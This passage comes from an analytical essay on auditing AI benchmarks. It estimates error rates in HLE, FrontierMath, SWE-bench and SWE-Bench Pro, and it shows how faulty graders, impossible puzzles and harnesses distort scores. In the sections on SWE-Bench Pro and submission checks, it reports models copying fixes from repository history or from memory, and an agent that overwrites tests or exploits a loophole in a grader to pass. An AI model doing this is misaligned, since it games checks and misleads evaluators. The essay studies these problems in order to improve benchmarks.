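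Phan and colleagues responded by adding their own audits to a later version of the HLE paper. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. The 18% rose to 25% when they counted every question to which even one expert objected, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. They add that experts disagree about as often on other benchmarks of this difficulty. Even if that is true, a model that answers a disputed question correctly can still lose the point.

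The rule for combining reviewers' opinions can matter as much as the reviewers. Suppose three reviewers each mistakenly object to 10% of sound questions, independently of one another. At least one of them will object to 27% of the sound questions, but two or more will object to only 3%. However, requiring two objections also misses more real errors. If each reviewer notices 60% of them, at least one will notice 94%, but two or more will notice only 65%.

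### HLE-Verified

In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its reference answer and its written rationale separately. Several frontier models also attempted each question eight times, to show where their answers differed from the reference answers. In-house experts then reviewed this evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged.

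For questions that seemed faulty but repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 went into an "uncertain" class, with notes on why they were uncertain and what expertise was needed to settle them.

One repaired question concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a draft model propose tokens that the main model accepts or rejects. The question asks what share of proposals the main model should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because the two run slightly different calculations on the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer could defend the original answer as a description of real systems, so the underlying fault may be that the question was ambiguous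 about whether it meant theory or practice.

The figure of 668 questions, or 27% of HLE, understates how many are sound. Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the rationale, which the grader never uses. The team also limited repairs to five fields in which it could settle disputes objectively (mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science), so a good history question could end up among the uncertain ones.

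A better estimate comes from the scores, which Zhai and colleagues report for the text-only questions. Most models gained 7 to 10 points on the whole test, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or reference answer had changed. If scores on the other questions stay the same, then the first gain is the second multiplied by the share of changed questions. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, so those made up about 26% of the test. Four other models' gains imply the same share. The last column of this table uses it to work out how each model did on the unchanged questions:

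| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

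The corrections didn't change the order of the models, although GPT-5.2 closed part of its gap with Gemini 3 Pro.

The corrected questions were much easier for the weaker models than the unchanged ones. Grok 4.1 solved 43% of the corrected questions and about 24% of the unchanged ones. Screening would produce this difference, because an easy question can get past the screening models if its reference answer is wrong. But errors in the revised set could also produce it. The team used models' answers as evidence in making corrections, so it may sometimes have changed a correct reference answer to the one that models tend to give. The unchanged questions also probably include the uncertain ones, some of which may still be defective.

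The whole team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, about as much as competing models, so there's no obvious sign that the repairs favoured it.

### Why the HLE estimates differ

The auditors looked at different questions and counted different things as faults:

| Auditors | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
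| FutureHouse | text-only chemistry and biology | published evidence directly conflicts with the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | HLE overall | expert disagreement | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | biology, chemistry and health | expert disagreement | about 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | biology, chemistry and health | a single dissenting expert | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | text-only, all subjects | the question or answer needed a change | about 26% |
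| Zhai and colleagues | all questions | any fault or doubt, including in the rationale | 73% |

For chemistry and biology, most of the disagreement between FutureHouse and HLE's builders goes away once they use similar rules. The remaining difference, 25% versus 29%, is within FutureHouse's margin of error if that margin is really about 7 points.

The 15.4% and the 26% are harder to reconcile. They probably differ partly because Zhai and colleagues also repaired notation and formatting, which accounted for 95% of the faults they found in the wording of computer science questions. Some of those faults wouldn't have stopped a model from answering correctly. But the 26% also leaves out every defective question in the uncertain class. A figure between 15% and 30% seems reasonable for HLE as a whole, but nobody has done an audit that would narrow that range much further.

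### The FrontierMath audit

From the start, Epoch AI had second reviewers check a random subsample of FrontierMath's problems, and it reported errors in about one in 20. According to systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems found two with wrong answers, six with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. Two out of 35 is close to one in 20, so the early estimate may have included only wrong answers. Including the problems with missing assumptions would raise the rate to 23%, if no problem had both faults. The sample was also so small that finding two wrong answers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

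Public scrutiny didn't reliably catch errors either. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post by a sceptical reader, points out that the first example problem Epoch AI published made no sense as stated. The problem's author confirmed that the statement contained a nonsensical formula, which apparently nobody had reported before.

Ordinary use of the benchmark exposed a few more faults, including the two in Tier 4 that Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes, but a systematic search found far more. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers then went through the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the group released a new version on 12 June with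 135 corrected problems and 12 fewer than before. These 147 problems are 42% of the original 350, which is more than the third flagged in May, so the later work must have found additional errors as well as any false alarms.

The error rate was similar across the difficulty levels, at 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 38% in Tier 4. But Epoch AI could repair 123 of the 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 and only 12 of the 19 in Tier 4.

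Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, by the commentator abvx, describes many of them as lost minus signs, off-by-one counts, and correct solutions miscopied into the checking code. Because of such an error, a model can do a day's worth of research mathematics and get no credit, even though the problem itself is no less deep.

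Epoch AI reports that scores on the new version are higher across the board and that the models rank in a similar order. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives Tier 4 scores on both versions for two systems:

| System | Original Tier 4 | Corrected Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% |

The Google system stayed ahead, but its lead fell from about 13 points to 3. Its original run, unlike GPT-5.5's, had no limit on computing, which may explain part of the original lead.

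The corrections probably don't explain all of GPT-5.5's improvement. Its original score corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems, and the corrected version has 41. Even if GPT-5.5 had originally failed all seven removed problems and all 12 repaired ones, then solved every repaired one, it would have scored 29 of 41, or 71%, slightly below the reported score. Something else must have helped a little, such as luck in a new run or different test settings. If GPT-5.5 did only as well on the repaired problems as on the sound ones, it would have scored about 59%, and other causes would account for the remaining 13 or 14 points.

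### How much label noise can explain

There is a simple way to estimate what a model would have scored without the defective items. Let S be its score and f the share of items that are defective. Suppose the model fails all the defective ones. Then all its successes come from the sound items, which make up a share 1 − f of the test, so its score on those is:

S / (1 − f)

| Reported score | 10% defective | 20% defective | 30% defective | 40% defective |
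|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 11% | 13% | 14% | 17% |
| 30% | 33% | 38% | 43% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% | 75% | 86% | 100% |

A low score stays low after correcting for wrong reference answers, even when there are many of them. Almost 88% of the items would have to be defective to turn a true score of 80% into a reported 10%, and HLE and FrontierMath have far fewer defective items than that. o1's launch score of 8.0% on HLE rises to about 11% if 26% of the questions are defective, and a launch score of 2% on FrontierMath rises to about 3.4% if 42% are. Both benchmarks were therefore beyond the models of the time, at least under the test conditions, and critics who say the errors made the launch scores meaningless overstate the problem.

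Errors in the reference answers matter much more once scores are high. If 30% of the items are defective and models get no credit on them, those items account for a third of the missing points when a model scores 10%, three quarters when it scores 60%, and all of them when it scores 70%. At high scores, a reader could easily mistake the benchmark's errors for weaknesses in the models.

The formula overcorrects if models sometimes pass defective items, as they did on HLE. A model may make the same mistake as the question writer, or guess the wrong option that the key wants, or understand a badly worded question anyway. If g is the model's success rate on defective items, its score on the sound ones is:

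(S − f × g) / (1 − f)

For Gemini 3 Pro on HLE, the simple formula gives 40.4 / 0.74, or about 55%. The fuller formula gives 48% with g at 19%.

The same correction gives a rough idea of how much headroom HLE has left. OpenAI reports a score of 65% with tools for Claude Fable 5.1. Assuming 26% of the questions are defective, the model scores 88% on the sound ones if it fails every defective question, or 81% if it passes a fifth of them. Either way, defective questions probably account for most of the missing 35 points.

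If models always fail defective items, the errors shrink every score by the same factor and can't change the ranking. This is partly why the order of the models stayed much the same on both benchmarks. The errors do shrink the gaps between models, so if 30% of the items are defective, a ten-point lead on the sound items becomes a seven-point lead overall. Rankings are less reliable when the errors are concentrated in one subject, because the model that is best at that subject loses the most points.

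### Choosing what to audit

An auditor who wants to know how many items are defective needs a random sample that includes items the models passed. Suppose the best model passes 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items and fails 800. The auditors check 100 items at random from each group and find three defective ones among the passes and 35 among the failures. They should weight each result by the size of its group:

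(200 × 0.03 + 800 × 0.35) / 1,000 = 28.6%

Someone who checked only the failures would report 35%.

Correcting the answer key only for items a model failed raises its score even if the model knows nothing. It is natural to check only those items, because that is where developers feel their model was treated unfairly. Suppose a model guesses at random on 1,000 four-option items, 100 of which have a wrong key. It gets about 250 right, 25 of them by matching a wrong key. Correcting all 100 keys would remove those 25 points and add 25 others, so its score would stay at 25%. Correcting only the keys for items it failed would add 25 points and remove none, so its score would rise to 27.5%.

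Checking the failures of only one developer's models can also bias a comparison between developers, because auditors will tend to miss the errors that lowered other developers' scores. All five models that gained credit from Epoch AI's repairs to the two Tier 4 problems were OpenAI's, though that may just mean that no other model had solved those problems.

Checking the questions a model fails is still the best way to repair a benchmark quickly, though not to estimate its error rate. Confident failures are especially useful to check. On the changed HLE questions, Zhai and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and how often it was right, where 0 is perfect. This fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs, so much of what had looked like overconfidence was the model being right when the key was wrong.

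### Blind review and uncertain cases

Reviewers should solve an item before they see the reference answer. A reviewer who has just read a plausible rationale may check that each step sounds reasonable without noticing that the question allows a different reading. Reviewers also shouldn't know whether models passed the item, or which of two competing answers came from a model. HLE-Verified fell short of this because its in-house experts could see the models' results when they made their decisions. It did have two expert teams propose repairs independently, which is a good safeguard against one team's idiosyncrasies.

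Nobody knows in advance how many errors the reviewers will miss. One way to find out is to plant some, for instance by changing a sign in a few answers that several experts have already confirmed. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and wrongly object to 5% of the confirmed items. If they then object to 20% of the benchmark, the estimated share of defective items is:

(0.20 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) ≈ 27%

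Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so this correction is approximate. It is still better than assuming the reviewers catch every error.

An "uncertain" class also lets auditors report which items they couldn't settle. Without it, some reviewers will accept any reference answer they can't refute, and others will reject any they can't confirm. Their totals will then differ even if they agree on which answers can be confirmed or refuted. With the extra class, auditors can report a range. For example, if 20% of the items are defective and 15% are uncertain, the true defect rate is between 20% and 35%, assuming the other judgements are correct. Auditors should also record what kind of fault each defective item has, since a wrong answer affects the score and an untidy rationale usually doesn't.

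Dropping all the uncertain items would leave fewer wrong reference answers in the benchmark, but would probably also make it easier, because the items that reviewers can't settle are often the ones that require the rarest expertise. It's better to publish scores both with and without these items.

### Letting models help

Models make audits much cheaper, and they can be very good at finding errors. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. The FrontierMath audit is an even stronger example, because the AI-assisted review flagged several times as many errors as the early human reviews had suggested.

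The main danger is circularity. If models both flag the faulty items and propose the corrections, the benchmark drifts towards the answers models already give, and their scores rise whether or not the corrections are right. Models are also unlikely to flag an item when they make the same mistake as the question writer, so the error stays in the benchmark and their wrong answers count as correct.

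There may also be a conflict of interest. According to abvx, GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find many of the FrontierMath errors, and it was one of the models whose scores then went up. Its maker, OpenAI, funded the benchmark and has access to some of the problems. This doesn't seem to have decided the ranking, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came top of the corrected version. But an audit would be more reassuring if it used models from several companies and human experts made the final decisions.

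Auditors can estimate how many errors the models miss by checking a random sample of the items the models didn't flag. Suppose models flag 100 items in a 300-item benchmark, and experts confirm that 80 of them have errors. The experts then check a random 50 of the other 200 items and find five more errors. That suggests about 20 errors among the unflagged items, or around 100 in the whole benchmark. Because five is a small count, the true number of missed errors could easily be half or double the estimate, but without the sample the auditors would have no basis for an estimate at all.

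## Checking the tasks and the graders

Checking reference answers is enough only when grading is a simple comparison. In many newer benchmarks, a model has to carry out a job, such as repairing a program or changing a flight booking. A good result can take many forms, so a grading program usually has to judge it. A capable model can then lose points because of a mistake in the grading program, the instructions, or the software environment.

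### How correct work fails and incomplete work passes

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its tasks from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of a report and the project's code from before programmers resolved it, and has to change the code to resolve it. The grader then runs tests, which are short programs that check how the code behaves. Some failed before the programmers' change and passed after it, so they should show whether the model has fixed the problem. Others passed both before and after, and show whether the model has broken something else. The model has to pass every test without seeing any of them.

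The programmers wrote these tests to check their own solution, so the tests sometimes require details that the report leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that finds mistakes in Python code. The task was to make pylint's diagrams use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The programmers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A model that solves the problem without creating a function of that name still fails, because the import fails before the tests check any diagrams.

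Sometimes the description omits whole requirements. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the programmers had fixed three problems with one function at once. The task describes only one of these problems, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but still failed the tests.

Instructions can also contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose instructions ask for one space where the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

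A task can also stop working after its release. OSWorld tests agents (models that carry out tasks step by step with tools) on everyday computer use, including browsing live websites. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section no longer worked, because the websites had changed and the grader still checked for parts of the old pages. They estimate that this lowered the best open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. Since 13 of 46 is 28%, the estimate implies that the agent would have passed all 13 broken tasks. The real loss may have been smaller.

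Other faults give models credit they haven't earned. KernelBench tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics processors. Its grader ran the programs on random numbers that were always arranged the same way, so it passed some that would have failed on other arrangements. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances partly cancel out in the total, so a plausible score is not evidence that the grading is accurate.

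### The making of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tried to remove SWE-bench's faulty tasks. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers on each. They found tests that might reject valid solutions in 61.1% of the tasks and vague descriptions in 38.3%. To pass one task, for example, code had to issue a warning with the exact wording that the original programmers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

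OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three reviewers found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540, of which 500 became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

These figures imply that GPT-4o could pass about 8% of the discarded tasks:

(16 − 0.317 × 33.2) / 0.683 ≈ 8

So the discarded tasks were much harder to pass, but not all impossible. OpenAI acknowledges that its strict rule probably also removed some sound tasks. Some of the discarded tasks may have been harder for legitimate reasons, which would make the clean-up look more effective than it was. To check this, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a developer and found that scores had also risen within the groups, which is good evidence that the original benchmark had understated what models could do.

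### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks defective:

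| Main fault | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand unstated details of the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check requirements missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. If the other 362 tasks had no such faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. That assumption is fairly reasonable, because o3 passed those tasks consistently, so their tests can't have rejected every solution. Even 16.4% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, given in its *SWE-bench Verified*, perhaps because OpenAI's reviewers examined each task much more closely.

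The audit covered tasks that o3 often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that accept incomplete work. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct solution. Such errors had put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard entries in the wrong position.

OpenAI also found that models could pass defective tasks using memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the project had added such a parameter around that time. A defective test like this favors models that were trained on the solution.

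To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark's tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or exact task details for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

### The move to SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a benchmark of longer tasks that also come from the histories of software projects. OpenAI said it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there. Early frontier models passed only 23.3% of the 731 public tasks, which seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement, but the best score reached 80.3% within eight months.

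In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after another audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents explored the code and ran the tests several times before a researcher made the final decision. The result was 200 tasks judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

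Both figures could be too low because the reviewers saw only tasks that the filter had selected, not a random sample of the other 445. The engineers also noticed tests that check too little more often than the pipeline did, naming this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Dropping it raised OpenAI's coding agent from 65 to 76 points on the index. The agent had scored only 31% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64% to 84% on the index's other tests. But OpenAI wasn't the first to find fault with the benchmark, and it had recommended SWE-Bench Pro until July.

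### How a model can pass broken tasks

If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% may look impossible. But a model can pass a broken task, and the best model must have passed quite a few of them. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, which is more than the number of tasks that either review left standing:

| | Pipeline's count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
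| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest broken tasks the model can have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks passed if it solved 90% of the others | 109 | 153 |

Tests that check too little explain some of these passes. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks by the pipeline's count and about 69 by the engineers'. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, it must also have passed at least 26 broken tasks with a different main fault by the pipeline's count, or at least 36 by the engineers'.

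Some of the remaining tasks may have been unfair but still solvable. A model could guess the name of a missing function from the style of the surrounding code, or remember the original solution. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the model's SWE-Bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorisation.

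Models could also look up the solution during the test, because the benchmark's software environment contained each project's full history, including the later fix. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that a review by the data company Datacurve found Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 doing this in more than 12% of the attempts it examined, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

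Finally, reviewers make mistakes, so some of the tasks may not have been broken. OpenAI hasn't published its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra notes, so outsiders can't work out how much each explanation contributed. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the results of such reviews and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

SWE-Bench Pro had serious faults, but the broken tasks don't fully account for the low early scores. Even if all 249 had been impossible, a model that passed 23.3% of the whole benchmark would have passed only 35% of the remaining tasks, so the benchmark was also hard for the models of the time.

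### Correcting a score for grader errors

Evaluators who know how often a grader makes mistakes can estimate what the score would have been without them. Let p be the share of tasks that a model really solves, r the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and w the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Then:

observed score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

Solving for p gives:

p = (observed score − w) / (1 − r − w)

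Suppose a grader rejects 24% of correct solutions and accepts 8.5% of wrong ones. If a model's observed score is 40%, its true success rate is:

(0.40 − 0.085) / (1 − 0.24 − 0.085) = 0.315 / 0.675 ≈ 47%

For the same grader, the correction has a very different effect on low scores:

| Observed score | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 40% | 47% |
| 60% | 76% |

Below about 26%, the corrected score is lower than the observed one, so a faulty grader can make a weak model look better than it is. A weak model produces many wrong solutions and few correct ones, which gives the grader more chances to accept wrong work than to reject correct work. If w is zero, the formula just divides the observed score by 1 − r, much like the simple correction for wrong reference answers.

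The correction assumes that r and w are the same for every model, which is often doubtful. A strong model may find unusual solutions that narrow tests reject, and its wrong solutions may be nearly right and so more likely to pass. Dividing by 0.675 also increases the standard error by about 50%, even before accounting for any uncertainty about r and w.

### What Datacurve measured

Datacurve published the 24% and 8.5% figures in May 2026 along with its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE. The company drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, for a total of 900 attempts. A language model then judged whether each attempt had really solved the problem, and Datacurve compared those judgments with the results of SWE-Bench Pro's tests.

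VentureBeat reports that the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. These figures must be shares of all attempts rather than r and w, meaning that 24% of attempts were correct but failed and 8.5% were wrong but passed. VentureBeat also reports that the tests misgraded about 32% of all attempts, and the two figures add up to 32.5%. If they were r and w, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of the two and couldn't exceed 24%.

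This changes the worked example. If 40% of the audited attempts passed, the corrected rate is found by removing the undeserved passes and adding the undeserved failures:

40 − 8.5 + 24 = 55.5%

The corrected rate is then about 56% instead of 47%. The corresponding values of r and w are also much higher than 24% and 8.5%, and they depend on how many of the audited attempts passed:

| Attempts that passed | Corrected rate | r | w |
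|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.5% | 53% | 16% |
| 40% | 55.5% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 65.5% | 37% | 25% |

The 15.5-point correction applies only to the attempts in the audit. For example, a model with an observed score of 5% can't have gained 8.5 points from wrong solutions that passed. To correct another model's score, evaluators need r and w, and even these may differ between models.

The audit also has no certain record of which solutions were correct. Datacurve's later technical report, *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), describes the result as a disagreement between the tests and the judge, which isn't the same as an error rate. If the judge accepted incorrect solutions, some of the rejections counted as wrong were correct. The 900 attempts also provide less evidence than 900 independent attempts would, because a faulty test tends to affect every attempt at its task. If attempts at the same task always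 had the same result, the standard error of the 24% would be nearly 8 percentage points.

Datacurve sells training data and was promoting a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had an interest in finding faults. But it published its tasks and the models' attempts, so others can repeat the work. On DeepSWE, the same kind of audit found that only 1.1% of attempts were correct but failed and 0.3% were wrong but passed. Datacurve's programmers write new tasks for DeepSWE and test what the code does, without requiring particular private functions. Faults still occurred, and *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) announced repairs to tasks affected by changes in outside software and the removal of tests that passed or failed unpredictably. Overall scores and model rankings stayed close to those of the first version.

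### Puzzles with no solution

An accurate grader doesn't help if the task is impossible. This was one of the main issues in a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple. They gave four kinds of puzzle to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles got larger, and the researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had fundamental limits.

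In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the condition for N pairs to cross in a boat that holds k people: either k must be at least 4 or N must be at most 2k − 1. The original experiments used a three-person boat for larger groups, which makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs. They included puzzles of that size, and models could only fail them.

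The researchers could have found this out with a short program. With six pairs, the 12 people and the boat can each be on one of two banks, so the program would have only 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements to search. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, recommends checking that puzzles can be solved before testing models on them.

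The comment also objected that the study confused reasoning with the ability to write out a long answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The model had to list every move, and the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. Most of the models had an output limit of 64,000 tokens, which would leave fewer than two tokens per move at 15 disks, even if the model wrote nothing else.

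Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version. They removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but argued that their main findings still held. The models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the solutions take 127 and 255 moves and fit easily within the output limit. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40.

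This reply shows that impossible puzzles and output limits don't explain all the failures. It is a less convincing defence of the conclusion about reasoning, because one wrong move made the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles and 8% of eight-disk puzzles. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply as solutions get longer, even if the model is equally reliable at every step.

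Shojaee and colleagues also partly answer this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move, five-disk puzzle almost perfectly but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, so length can't be the only problem. They suggest the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. That would be a real weakness, but a different one from being unable to carry out many steps.

### Submissions with a known result

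Evaluators can find many of these faults by giving the grader work whose quality they already know. Zhu and colleagues include several such checks in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two requirements. *Task validity* means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the intended capability. *Outcome validity* means the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported their results.

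On the airline section of τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can handle customers' requests, an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%. In 38% of the tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader counted these tasks as successes if the booking records stayed the same, so the empty agent passed them. Without this comparison, a reader might have thought that the GPT-4o agent could handle about a third of the requests.

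A grader should get the following four submissions right:

| Submission | Correct verdict | Likely fault if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The builders' own solution | pass | a broken environment, or tests that contradict the solution |
| A correct solution by someone who saw only the instructions | pass | unstated details, missing requirements or misleading instructions |
| No work at all | fail | a success condition that holds from the start |
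| A solution that leaves out one requirement | fail | tests that check too little |

The builders' own solution is the easiest to try, since it usually exists already. If it fails, something is wrong, but finding out what takes further work. *Auditing DeepSWE* notes that the fault may lie in the solution, the tests or the environment, and may have been there from the start or appeared later.

If the builders' solution passes, the task is possible, but the tests may still be too narrow. In the pylint task, the original solution passes because it contains the function that the tests import. Only a solution by someone who hasn't seen the original can reveal that kind of fault. A skilled programmer has to write that solution from scratch, so builders of large benchmarks may be able to check only a random sample of tasks this way.

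Evaluators should also make sure agents can't tamper with the grading. SWE-Lancer, another software benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but agents could overwrite the files without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

Unexpected patterns in trial runs are another warning sign. If agents consistently fail tasks that look easy, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard ones, there may be a shortcut. While applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one type of attack. The agent was supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether anything had contacted it, so the agent could pass by contacting the server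 directly. Success rates fell by 10% after they closed this loophole.

A task that passes these checks at launch can still break later. OSWorld's Chrome tasks broke because they relied on websites that other people could change. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when the benchmark comes out. Where that isn't possible, evaluators can rerun the builders' solutions before each round of testing and set aside any task whose solution no longer passes.

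## Checking whether the test conditions held the models back

Even a benchmark with sound tasks and an accurate grader can understate what a model can do. The harness determines what the model sees, which tools it has and what it remembers between steps, and the evaluators choose how many tokens and attempts to allow. The score therefore depends on these conditions as well as on the model. To find out whether a condition lowered the score, evaluators can rerun the same items on the same model with only that condition changed.

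### Changing one condition

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on the same 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, changing only which of the benchmark's four agent designs they used. GPT-4o solved 10 tasks with its best design and 6 with its worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 and 8, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 10 and 7.

In one run of 15 tasks, a gap of four could be luck, especially between the best and worst of four designs. The same design came last for all three models, which is stronger evidence of a real difference. If the designs were equally good, that would happen about one time in 16.

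Larger tests have found effects of similar size. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro as 45.9% with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that whether a harness helped or hurt depended on the model. It also cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so a low score can simply mean that the evaluators connected the harness badly.

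Across many benchmarks, the choice of model usually affects scores more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that the range of scores due to the model was 5.2 times the range due to the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a striking exception.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

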